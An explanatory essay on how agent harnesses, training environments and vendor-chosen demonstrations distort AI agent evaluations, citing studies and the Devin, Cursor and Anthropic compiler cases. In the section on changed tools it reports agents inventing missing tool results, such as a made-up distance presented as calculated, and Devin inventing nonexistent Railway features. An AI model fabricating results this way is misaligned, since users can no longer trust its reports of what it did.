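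The reruns also show that a single comparison can mislead. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-swe-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that anyone with only that run would have reported as a harness effect. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

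Liu and Han calculated that running each harness once on 445 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. With 45 tasks, the chance of detecting even a 13-point difference would be only about half. A five-point gain that a vendor reports from a single run on a few dozen tasks is therefore very weak evidence of a real improvement.

The harness often made a larger difference to cost than to the number of tasks solved. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest on the hard tasks, with no detectable gain in the number solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference in cost was only 8%.

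### Vendors' own harnesses on harder tasks

Harness effects look larger in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026). Li, Zhou and colleagues tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks: TUA-Bench for general terminal use, ALE-CLI for professional work, and 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line problems. They also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The table compares each of these vendor harnesses with the four others running the same model.

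| Model and vendor harness | Benchmark | Vendor harness | Average of four others | Best of four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | TUA-Bench | 68.9 | 61.9 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | ALE-CLI | 54.3 | 49.5 | 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 40.9 | 57.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | TUA-Bench | 63.7 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | ALE-CLI | 56.3 | 54.5 | 58.5 |
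| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 60.3 |

Li and colleagues compare each vendor harness with the best alternative and conclude that the vendor's is not reliably the best choice. This comparison puts the vendor harness at a disadvantage, because choosing the highest of four single runs favors lucky results. Against the average of the four, Claude Code was 5 to 8 points ahead, while Codex ranged from slightly behind to about 2 points ahead. Claude Code's lead may come from being a good harness in general rather than from a home advantage. No other model was run in it, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

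Changing the harness could also reverse the ranking of models. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks in OpenHands and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, a lightweight harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Each configuration ran only once, but Claude's 17-task drop is too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

Records of the runs suggest why. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 PI runs on two of the benchmarks got stuck on a command that never returned. GPT usually set its own limits, so it had less need for a default. The model Kimi K3 often called the editing tool without supplying the required text. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures, and 48 of Kimi's runs ended that way. On all three benchmarks, Kimi scored highest in openJiuwen, a harness that catches more of these errors, with a lead of 5.6 to 11.1 points over its next-best harness.

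A developer can also deliberately tailor a harness to one model's weaknesses. Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Building*, used an automatic search to build a separate harness for each of three open models that repair security flaws. On benchmarks the search had not used, success rates rose by 10.6 to 36.1 points. The harnesses did not necessarily help other models, and each model gained most from its own. A company that replaces the model in a tailored harness may therefore lose part of the gain, even if the new model is stronger.

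### Why training in one harness makes moving harder

A model's preferences can become tied to details of its training harness that have nothing to do with the task. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to carry out simple tasks on web pages. At each step, the model received the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions as labelled fields. Reversing the order of the fields changed neither their contents nor the best action in any situation, but it cut the model's success rate from 85.0% to 19.2%. Showing the actions as a list had little effect (86.0%), while reassigning the codes for the actions lowered the success rate to between 57% and 68%.

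Their analysis splits a model's performance in a harness into two parts:

J = C − M

Here J is the model's expected return, which is its reward minus a penalty for departing from the untrained model's behaviour. The ceiling C is the highest return that any model could achieve in that harness, and the mismatch M is what this model loses by choosing differently from the best one. The mismatch is

M = τ/(1 − γ) · E[KL(Π ‖ Π\*)]

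where Π and Π\* are the probabilities that the model and the best possible model assign to each action. KL measures how far apart those probabilities are, and E averages it over the situations the model reaches. The constants γ and τ set the weight of later rewards and of the penalty.

For a move from a home harness to another one, this gives

J(home) − J(away) = [C(home) − C(away)] + [M(away) − M(home)]

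The first bracket is the part of the drop that even a perfectly adapted model would show, because the new harness offers less. The second is the home advantage. When Mu and colleagues reversed the fields, the ceiling stayed at 0.438 while the mismatch rose from 0.015 to 0.484. Home advantage therefore accounts for the whole drop in return, from 0.423 to −0.046.

A better harness can also lower a model's score at first. When Mu and colleagues let the model make two clicks in one step, the ceiling rose slightly, but the mismatch rose about ten times as much and success fell. After further training in the new harness, the model outperformed one given the same amount of extra training in the old harness. A developer who compared the harnesses without retraining the model would have chosen the old one.

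The same problem affects larger models that learn from recordings of agents at work. Developers of open coding models often collect these recordings in only one harness, OpenHands. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested two such models, SWE-Lego and Nebius, in three other harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. It also tested the base models they were developed from, which had no such training and so can serve as the reference solver.

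| Move from OpenHands to | Trained model | Its drop | Base model's drop | Adjusted drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | SWE-Lego | 8.4 points | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |
| OpenCode | SWE-Lego | 44.2 points | 10.6 points | 33.6 points |
| mini-swe-agent | SWE-Lego | 15.0 points | 21.0 points | −6.0 points |
| Claude Code | Nebius | 3.7 points | −1.6 points | 5.3 points |
| OpenCode | Nebius | 13.9 points | −2.4 points | 16.3 points |
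| mini-swe-agent | Nebius | 29.3 points | 11.2 points | 18.1 points |

Other work often cites Nebius's 29-point drop in mini-swe-agent, but its base model also lost 11 points there, so about 18 points are home advantage. SWE-Lego's largest drop was in OpenCode, which cannot read the format SWE-Lego uses for tool calls, so most attempts contained no usable action. In mini-swe-agent, SWE-Lego lost less than its base model did. The OpenHands scores of both trained models come from their developers, so differences in setup may account for some of these gaps.

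Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the problem to planning habits, since some harnesses require a plan before any editing and others do not. Asking Nebius to write a plan first raised its scores by only 2.4 points in Claude Code and 2.2 in OpenCode, a small part of the loss in OpenCode. They argue that a model also learns less visible habits, such as when to stop exploring and start editing.

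*CoTrace* (2026) found a similar dependence in Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model developed alongside its harness. Supervised training taught the model to imitate successful attempts, while reinforcement learning rewarded it for solving tasks. The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repository tasks that were not used in training or in the harness search. Each version of the model ran in both mini-swe-agent and the harness developed with that version.

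| Version of the model | mini-swe-agent | Its own harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.7% | 37.3% | 2.6 points |
| After supervised training | 24.7% | 35.0% | 10.3 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 41.0% | 4.3 points |

Compared with the untrained model, supervised training increased the home advantage by 7.7 points and reinforcement learning increased it by 1.7. In mini-swe-agent, the supervised version ended 155 attempts without producing any code change, compared with 64 in its own harness. Imitation may have taught it the routines of one harness more than general problem-solving. Even in its own harness, the supervised version did slightly worse on these tasks than the untrained model.

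There is only weak evidence so far that training a model in several harnesses makes it less dependent on any one of them. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on attempts from four harnesses. Two versions of the training raised its average pass rate in those harnesses by 0.48 and 0.77 points. In a fifth harness, not used in training, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points. The gains in the four training harnesses were too small for the experiment to show whether a larger gain would have extended to the fifth.

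The choice of harness affected this small model's performance far more than the training did. Its average pass rate ranged from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues also tested Nex-N1, a model trained on a mixture of formats, which scored 50.5% in OpenHands but 15.6% in mini-swe-agent. Training examples that included an explicit plan gave better results. A model trained on 576 such attempts in Claude Code also improved in other harnesses.

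### When the harness matters

A 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 is compatible with differences within 5 points on most coding comparisons because the two kinds of task place different demands on memory. In a repository, an agent can reopen a file whose contents it has forgotten, and it can rerun a failed test. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the rules are not written on the screen, so the agent has to infer them from its own experiments. If the harness deletes both the experiments and the reasoning, the agent has to use more moves to rediscover the rules, which lowers its score.

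Lencevicius tested this explanation directly in short artificial tasks that compared deleting information the agent could recover with deleting information it couldn't. An agent saw a fact early on and later had to choose it from ten options. With its full history available, the model gpt-6-luna chose correctly in all 200 attempts. It did the same when the harness deleted old messages but let the agent look the fact up again. When the messages were deleted and the agent couldn't look the fact up, it chose correctly in only 15, about as many as by guessing. Anthropic's claude-haiku-5-5 chose correctly in all 200 attempts with the lookup and in none without it.

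Longer tasks give a harness more chances to lose something important. In ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the Standard harness cleared 83% of the levels it reached among the first two, and the adapter cleared 94%. From the fourth level onwards, the figures were 58% and 84%. Lencevicius cautions that these rates mostly reflect where each run stopped, since a run can fail only one level.

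Liu and Han found that 11 of 45 attempts at hard coding tasks by Qwen3.8-27B in mini-swe-agent ended because the conversation became too long for the model. The model also failed most of those tasks in the two harnesses that shorten conversations, so length alone does not explain the failures.

The model's own abilities also matter. A model that sets time limits, corrects malformed tool calls and keeps useful notes can manage in a plain harness, while a small or narrowly trained one may depend on software that does these things for it. Stronger models have also scored higher in ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, where OpenAI's results rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra still scored about 30 points higher with OpenAI's memory features than in the Standard harness.

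## Training in one environment and working in another

Training can make a model's performance depend on a particular environment as well as a particular harness. In experiments with small models, most of the improvement from training in one environment disappeared when the agent moved to a different one.

### How training fits a model to its environment

There are two common ways to train an agent. Supervised fine-tuning uses recordings of successful attempts. At each step, the model sees the history h, which consists of the request and all earlier actions and replies. Training then makes the recorded action a more probable by minimising

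L = −E[log π(a | h)]

where π(a | h) is the probability that the model assigns to the action, and E averages over all recorded steps. If every recording uses a tool called `search_map_coordinates` to find a location, the model can reduce L by memorising the name without reading the tool's description. If the recordings contain no errors, the model also gets no practice in recovering from one.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself and receives a reward R for each attempt. A popular version called GRPO compares several attempts at the same task:

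Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Training makes the actions in attempt i more probable if Aᵢ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while six fail and earn 0. Then Aᵢ is about 1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure.

Because the model makes its own mistakes, it has to deal with error messages. But it still learns only what earns a reward in that environment. If the environment lists the valid actions at every step, the model can come to rely on the list. If every training task has a solution, declining to answer never earns a reward.

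### Practice levels in video games

Researchers measured this kind of home advantage in video games before language models became agents. In CoinRun, a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin, and software can generate any number of levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new ones. The table gives the share of levels completed by the better of two network designs.

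| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 points |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 points |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% | 6.9 points |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 points |

The same software generated both kinds of level, so they were equally difficult on average and the raw drop needs no adjustment for difficulty. The home advantage almost disappeared with 16,000 training levels. Scores on the training levels were high throughout, so they did not reveal the problem. The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game, the drop was still 11.7 points with 16,000 levels and disappeared only at about 128,000.

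*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to a collection of 16 games called Procgen. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. In one experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several, but their scores on randomly ordered levels showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

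These agents began with no knowledge, whereas a language model starts with a lot of knowledge about shops, kitchens and search engines. But a new level is only a small change, because the controls and rules stay the same.

### One training environment and four others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested language models in five environments with different rules and actions:

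- WebShop is a simulated online shop.
- SearchQA requires answering questions with a search engine.
- TextCraft is a text game about crafting items from Minecraft.
- AlfWorld is a text simulation of household chores.
- BabyAI involves moving through a grid of rooms, also described in text.

A separate agent was trained with GRPO in each environment, and every agent was then tested in all five. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The first row shows the untrained model's scores, and the other rows show the change in points after training. WebShop and BabyAI award partial credit, so their scores are not strictly pass rates.

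| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained score | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| AlfWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The agents gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment where they trained and 3.4 points in the others. For a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of the model, the averages were 50.7 and 3.3. Less than a tenth of the average gain carried over in either case, although 15 of the larger model's 20 scores in other environments rose. With the untrained model as the reference solver, the adjusted drops are about 38 points for the larger model and 47 for the smaller one.

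The gains carried over much better to different tasks in the same environment. Xi and colleagues classed tasks as easy or hard by how often the untrained 7B model solved them. Training on only the easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard WebShop tasks from 17.4 to 77.5. A test on held-out WebShop tasks would therefore make the training look very general, even though the same kind of training added only a few points in other environments.

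Skills carried over best when two environments required similar work. Training in SearchQA helped even more in WebShop than it did in SearchQA. The untrained model typed the shopper's whole instruction into the search box, while the trained one wrote focused queries and picked the relevant details out of long results. An agent trained in AlfWorld had not learned these skills, and in one SearchQA task it repeated nearly the same search until it failed.

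Feedback also affects how well an agent works in a new environment. AlfWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid action, so an agent new to it learns little from a mistake. Training elsewhere lowered the 7B model's AlfWorld score in two of four cases.

The largest drop was in the 7B model's WebShop score, which fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues attribute this to BabyAI's list of valid actions, which the agent came to depend on and did not have in WebShop. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. Dependence on the list should have hurt both models, so the explanation is incomplete at best. Repeating the training several times would show whether the drop is systematic or due to chance in a single run.

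The agents also made a different mix of errors outside the environment they were trained in. Xi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify the errors. In WebShop, contradictions and forgotten steps made up 4.3% of errors by agents trained there and 21.9% of errors by agents trained elsewhere.

After training in a second environment, the 7B agent performed well there without getting worse in the first. Trained in WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 86.3 in WebShop and 82.5 in TextCraft, about as high as agents trained in only one of them. The second environment added little to performance elsewhere. Across all 20 ordered pairs, scores in the three environments the agent had not trained in rose by an average of 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment. The result depended heavily on the pair and its order. Training in AlfWorld and then SearchQA raised scores in the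 other environments by an average of 15.1 points, while training in AlfWorld and then WebShop lowered them by an average of 4.9.

### When a familiar environment changes

Even when an agent stays in one environment, its tools can be renamed or stop working. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, using 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. One tool turns a place's name into coordinates, another turns coordinates into a phone number, and others return distances or ticket prices. They replaced the real names and numbers with random strings so a model could not answer from memory.

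Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. They then changed one of four things: the user's requests, the tools, the tools' replies, or the whole subject area. Before any change, the pass rate was 29.3% for the untrained model, 82.3% after fine-tuning and 91.4% after reinforcement learning. The table gives the drop from those rates in percentage points. For changes made to one tool at a time, the figure is an average over three tools.

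| Change | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests: indirect wording | 8.4 | 4.0 | 16.6 |
| Requests: irrelevant text added | 15.3 | 7.0 | 30.3 |
| Tools: random name | 6.9 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Tools: familiar name, new function | 8.5 | 32.5 | 22.7 |
| Tools: lookups run in reverse | 9.1 | 42.6 | 47.7 |
| Replies: empty | 9.5 | 27.0 | 28.9 |
| Replies: error that names a substitute tool | 6.2 | 24.9 | 2.2 |
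| Subject: medical instead of geographic | 2.5 | 23.1 | 3.5 |

The untrained model can again serve as the reference solver. For the reversed lookups, the adjusted drop is about 34 points after fine-tuning and 39 after reinforcement learning. Both agents tended to follow the order of steps from training, even though the new tool descriptions gave the reverse order. For the change of subject, the adjusted drop is about 21 points after fine-tuning and 1 after reinforcement learning. The untrained model started low and had less room to fall, but using odds instead of points gives similar results in both cases.

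The single-tool figures understate how badly an agent handles a changed tool, because many tasks never use that tool. For example, about 28% of the tasks involved distances. When the distance tool returned an error that named a substitute, the fine-tuned agent's pass rate over all tasks fell by 24 points, so it must have failed most of the tasks that needed the tool.

The agent trained with reinforcement learning generally handled changes to the tools better than the fine-tuned agent, but handled changes to the requests worse. When the wording changed, the fine-tuned agent lost fewer points than even the untrained model. The choice of training method might therefore depend on whether a company expects its software to change or its customers to write long, rambling messages. Both trained agents still outperformed the untrained model after every change in the table. Halfway through fine-tuning,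 however, the agent solved only 13.4% of tasks with reversed lookups, compared with the untrained model's 20.2%.

The two agents also made different mistakes. When a reply named a substitute tool, the fine-tuned agent often carried on as if the original call had succeeded and invented the missing result, while the agent trained by reinforcement learning usually switched tools. When a necessary tool failed and had no substitute, the agents should have declined to answer. In one such case, the fine-tuned agent made up a distance and presented it as calculated. The reinforcement-learning agent noted that the tool was unavailable, then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. Lv and colleagues trace this to the reward, since every training task had an answer.

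They also tested a remedy by altering 30% of the fine-tuning examples to include errors, impossible tasks and renamed tools. The share of impossible tasks that the agent declined rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. In the test that gave a familiar tool name a new function, the agent lost 4.1% of its original pass rate, compared with 50.4% before. Developers can add this kind of variety without a new environment, but they have to anticipate what might change. An agent trained with only impossible tasks added learned to decline them but still handled redirected tools badly.

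The Beijing tools were simulated, so Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live mapping service and retrained both agents. The same patterns appeared, but the results still come from a single small model.

### Web agents on more sites

The best-known evidence that web agents do worse on unfamiliar sites is from early 2025, when developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark covering 15 websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi et al., 2025) tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new set of 300 tasks on 136 websites. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks, and most of the others did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

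Both benchmarks use live sites, so the comparison is between a few sites and many, not between copies and the real web. The new tasks were also harder. Xue and colleagues built a very simple agent that types a query into Google and opens one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but 22% of a sample from the new benchmark, a drop of 29 points. If Operator scored 90% on WebVoyager, it also dropped by 29 points, and subtracting the simple agent's drop leaves zero. Adjusting with odds instead of percentage points leaves a drop of about ten points.

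This crude reference solver cannot operate a website, so its score mainly reflects how many tasks have a shortcut through Google. Xue and colleagues also told the six agents not to use Google and had people grade the results, whereas WebVoyager used an automatic grader that often disagreed with human judgement. The results show convincingly that 90% was a poor guide to how agents handled ordinary web tasks, but they don't show how much of the difference was due to unfamiliar sites.

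Websites also change after an agent is trained on them. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of recorded web tasks, and found that by 2025, 47% were impossible or had an outdated solution. An agent fine-tuned on the recordings would have encountered many unfamiliar pages on the same sites.

Later in 2025, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tested 12 models on Online-Mind2Web in two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use. GPT-5 in SeeAct came first with 42.3% and cost $171. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use scored 40.0% and cost $1,577. These scores are not directly comparable with Operator's 61%, because Operator ran as OpenAI's own product. The models are also more than a year old, and current ones are much stronger at most agent tasks. A direct test of home advantage would run one current agent on a copied website and on the live original, with the same tasks and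 graders.

### What more training environments add

Developers hope to reduce home advantage by training agents in many environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) notes that "environment scaling" is used for three different practices: collecting more attempts at the same benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, and building environments with new rules. Xi and colleagues' results suggest why the distinction matters, since training in WebShop helped agents a lot with new shopping tasks and little with anything else.

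The largest such experiment is *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance. Its software searches the web for real data on thousands of subjects, then writes tools for working with the data and tasks to test them. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. As the number of training environments rose from zero to 1,978, the average score on four groups of benchmark tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Gains shrank after about 500 environments.

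That is a much larger improvement than the 3.8 points Xi and colleagues' agents gained in other environments after training in two. This may be partly because the new environments were more like the training ones. Every environment in *Agent-World* consists of a database and a set of tools, and the benchmarks also test tool use. An agent that has practised with thousands of tools probably finds a new one easier to use, but it may have learned little that helps it in a grid of rooms.

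*EnvFactory* (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in 50, 75 or 85 environments. The models did better on unfamiliar tool-use tasks with more environments, though the last increase helped less. With 85 environments and 2,575 tasks, the method outperformed others that used far more of both, so the quality of the environments matters as well as their number.

More environments usually bring more training tasks, which could explain some of these gains. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) partly tests this by training Llama 3.1 8B on either 25,000 real programming problems or 20,000 artificial ones spread over four environments. The version trained on artificial problems did better on mathematics problems, which neither version had trained on, despite having fewer examples. The artificial problems differed from the real ones in kind as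 well as variety, so the cause is still uncertain. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to harnesses by varying them during training.

These training experiments all used models with at most 14 billion parameters. A company that trains a small open model on its own software should expect most of the gain to be limited to that software, unless the next environment requires similar skills. The results are much weaker evidence about the strongest models, whose developers use training environments that outsiders cannot inspect. GPT-6 Astra mastered unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games, but those share a format with the public ones, so they are an easier test of transfer than going from shopping tasks to household tasks. The household tasks in these experiments were text simulations, so the results reveal little about how a physical robot would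 manage in an unfamiliar home.

Closed models also seem to act on expectations that do not fit the environment. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 30 failed attempts by GPT-5-mini on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. In 11, the agent acted without first getting information it needed. For example, when a user asked it to delete a payment card from all apps, it deleted the card from one and assumed that no other app had stored it. In another 10, the agent had already seen the information but acted against it.

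Jiang and colleagues then added a second agent that checks the current state of the apps before every action that would change something. On the harder tasks, combining this check with a prompt to explore first raised GPT-5-mini's pass rate from 42.0% to 62.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 10.8 points. The check required no training and no knowledge of the particular apps, so a developer could use it in an unfamiliar environment. Jiang and colleagues did not compare familiar apps with unfamiliar ones, and the agent might make the same assumptions in both.

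## Vendor demonstrations and who picks the tasks

In the training experiments, researchers fixed the tasks before the agents ran. A vendor staging a demonstration usually picks the task, sometimes after watching the agent attempt several. The agent can then look far more reliable than it is, even if everything the vendor shows is genuine.

### How selection works

A vendor makes four choices that affect how good its agent looks:

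- The task: it can try many tasks and show one that the agent does well.
- The attempt: it can run the same task repeatedly and publish the best recording.
- The stopping point: it can end the recording, or call a project finished, before faults appear.
- The help: its engineers can prepare the setting, give hints or restart a stuck agent.

The effect of repeated attempts is easy to calculate. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in n tries is

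1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of producing at least one clean recording in ten tries.

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries | 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A viewer who doesn't know the number of tries can infer little from one recording of a success. An agent with a 90% success rate is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten tries, but so is an agent with a 30% rate. If the vendor announces a single attempt in advance, the better agent is three times as likely to succeed.

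Real tries are not independent in this way, because some tasks are much easier for an agent than others. Koc (2026) reports in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts at 100 everyday office tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed about 95% of tasks at least once in three tries and 24% all three times. The actual figures were 75.1% and 48.8%. It therefore passed about half the tasks every time, failed a quarter every time and had mixed results on the rest, though inconsistent grading may explain some of the variation. With an agent like this, a vendor gains less from repeating one task than the formula suggests, and more from choosing a task that is easy for the agent.

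Help can have a large effect too. If a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it will finish about 36% of such jobs alone. If an engineer can correct one mistake per job, it will finish about 74%.

### Devin's launch and the trials that followed

In March 2024, the startup Cognition launched Devin, an agent that works in its own computing environment with a browser, a code editor and a command line. Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* includes videos of Devin building and deploying an app, fixing bugs in an open-source book on competitive programming, and setting up fine-tuning for a language model from a link to a research repository. Cognition also wrote that it had given Devin real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork "and it could do those too". The company chose the jobs and the recordings, and at first only selected users could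 try Devin.

Futurism quotes Carl Brown, a software engineer with the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, who objected in April 2024 that the Upwork video "makes it look like Devin did a bunch of work". The customer had asked for instructions on setting up existing software, but Devin wrote code. Some of the errors it fixed were in files that did not exist in the customer's repository, so Devin had apparently created those files. If so, the video is evidence that Devin could correct its own mistakes, but not that it could do the job the customer had advertised.

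A later demonstration, at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2024, left the mistakes in. According to AI Engineer, Cognition's Scott Wu asked Devin to build a game in which players match speakers' names to their faces. The first version displayed each speaker's name on the photograph, which gave away the answer. Wu acknowledged that he might not have specified the requirement precisely enough. Viewers could see that Devin needed a correction, which made the demonstration a better guide to ordinary use.

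Cognition released Devin widely in December 2024, and a team at the AI company Answer.AI spent a month giving it their own tasks. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) lists all 20 tasks.

| Type of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 0 | 5 | 0 |

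Devin succeeded at three tasks, or 15%. In one, it wrote a script that copied data from a Notion database into Google Sheets, reading the documentation itself and guiding the user through Google's settings. The team could not predict which tasks would work, and Devin failed at some that resembled its early successes.

All three successes came from the 11 tasks that did not depend on existing code. At least three of the five attempts to change existing code failed because Devin could not work with nbdev, a tool Answer.AI relies on for writing software in notebooks, even though the team had supplied a lot of documentation and examples. This pattern fits a home advantage, but chance alone would put all three successes among those 11 tasks about one time in seven.

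Devin produced what looked like a working colour theme for a website, but when a team member tried to modify it, the theme turned out to do nothing, and the page was just showing the default colours. A recording that ended when the page loaded would have made this failure look like a success.

Tasks chosen by outsiders can also be unfair to an agent. One of Answer.AI's inconclusive tasks was impossible because it required something that the hosting service Railway does not support. Devin still spent more than a day on it and invented features that Railway lacks, which exposed a real weakness. The team was lenient elsewhere, counting some research notes as a success although the code in them was not fully correct.

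At the launch, Cognition had also reported that Devin solved 13.86% of the SWE-bench tasks it attempted, roughly three times the rate of earlier systems. That is very close to Answer.AI's 15%, though the match is partly luck, since 3 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Still, the benchmark score would have led a buyer to expect Devin to fail most tasks, which the videos would not have done.

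An engineer at another AI company, Liquid AI, had a similar experience. In *Testing Devin* (2024), Devin fully completed one of ten tasks on the company's chat application and partly completed another, for $212. Yet the company kept its subscription. The same engineer's *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) recommended expecting Devin to do 30% to 50% of the work and breaking large functions into smaller ones that are easier to test. Picking tasks that suit the agent inflates the results of a demonstration, but it is a sensible way for a user to get more out of the product. These trials ended in April 2025, so they are a poor guide to what Devin can do now.

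### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described running hundreds of agents on single software projects. One was FastRender, a web browser written from scratch in the programming language Rust. Willison (2026) explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that planning agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. The result was more than a million lines of code.

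Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the agents had run for a week without human intervention and that the browser "kind of works". His post attracted over 6 million views, according to Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026). Cursor had chosen the project, designed the agent system and decided when to announce the result.

Cursor had published the code, so other people could try to build it, and some failed. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, cite a bug report about 32 build errors and the project's lack of releases or a stable branch. Another developer searched the project's history for a version that compiled cleanly and did not find one.

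Willison did get the browser running and posted screenshots. He then recorded a conversation with Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer behind the project, and introduced it in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). The reports of failed builds and the screenshots may both be accurate, because agents were changing the code rapidly, and code that failed to build one day could have worked a few days later. A customer would still need to know which version worked.

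Better evidence that agents could write a browser came a few days later. On January 27, Willison (2026) reported that one engineer working with one agent had built a solid basic renderer, the part of a browser that draws pages, in three days. The renderer had 20,000 lines of Rust, about a fiftieth of the code in Cursor's project. This supports Cursor's broader point about what coding agents can do, but it weakens the case for using hundreds of them. It also doesn't replicate Cursor's week without human intervention, because a skilled engineer directed the work throughout.

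### Anthropic's C compiler

Anthropic published a similar experiment in February 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build a bootable version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. It also compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

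Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, did not write the compiler's code and spent most of his effort on the environment the agents worked in. He found good test suites and wrote new tests for each type of mistake he noticed. When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic checks. He also kept the tests' output short, because long output crowds out other information in the model's limited working memory. As with OpenAI's agent-written codebase, the result reflects the quality of this preparation as well as the model's ability.

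All 16 agents got stuck on the same bug when they tried to compile Linux, and they overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a test harness that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve those files, so each agent could work on a different part. This preparation would be hard to repeat on most projects, because a company that wants a program unlike any existing one has no finished version to compare against.

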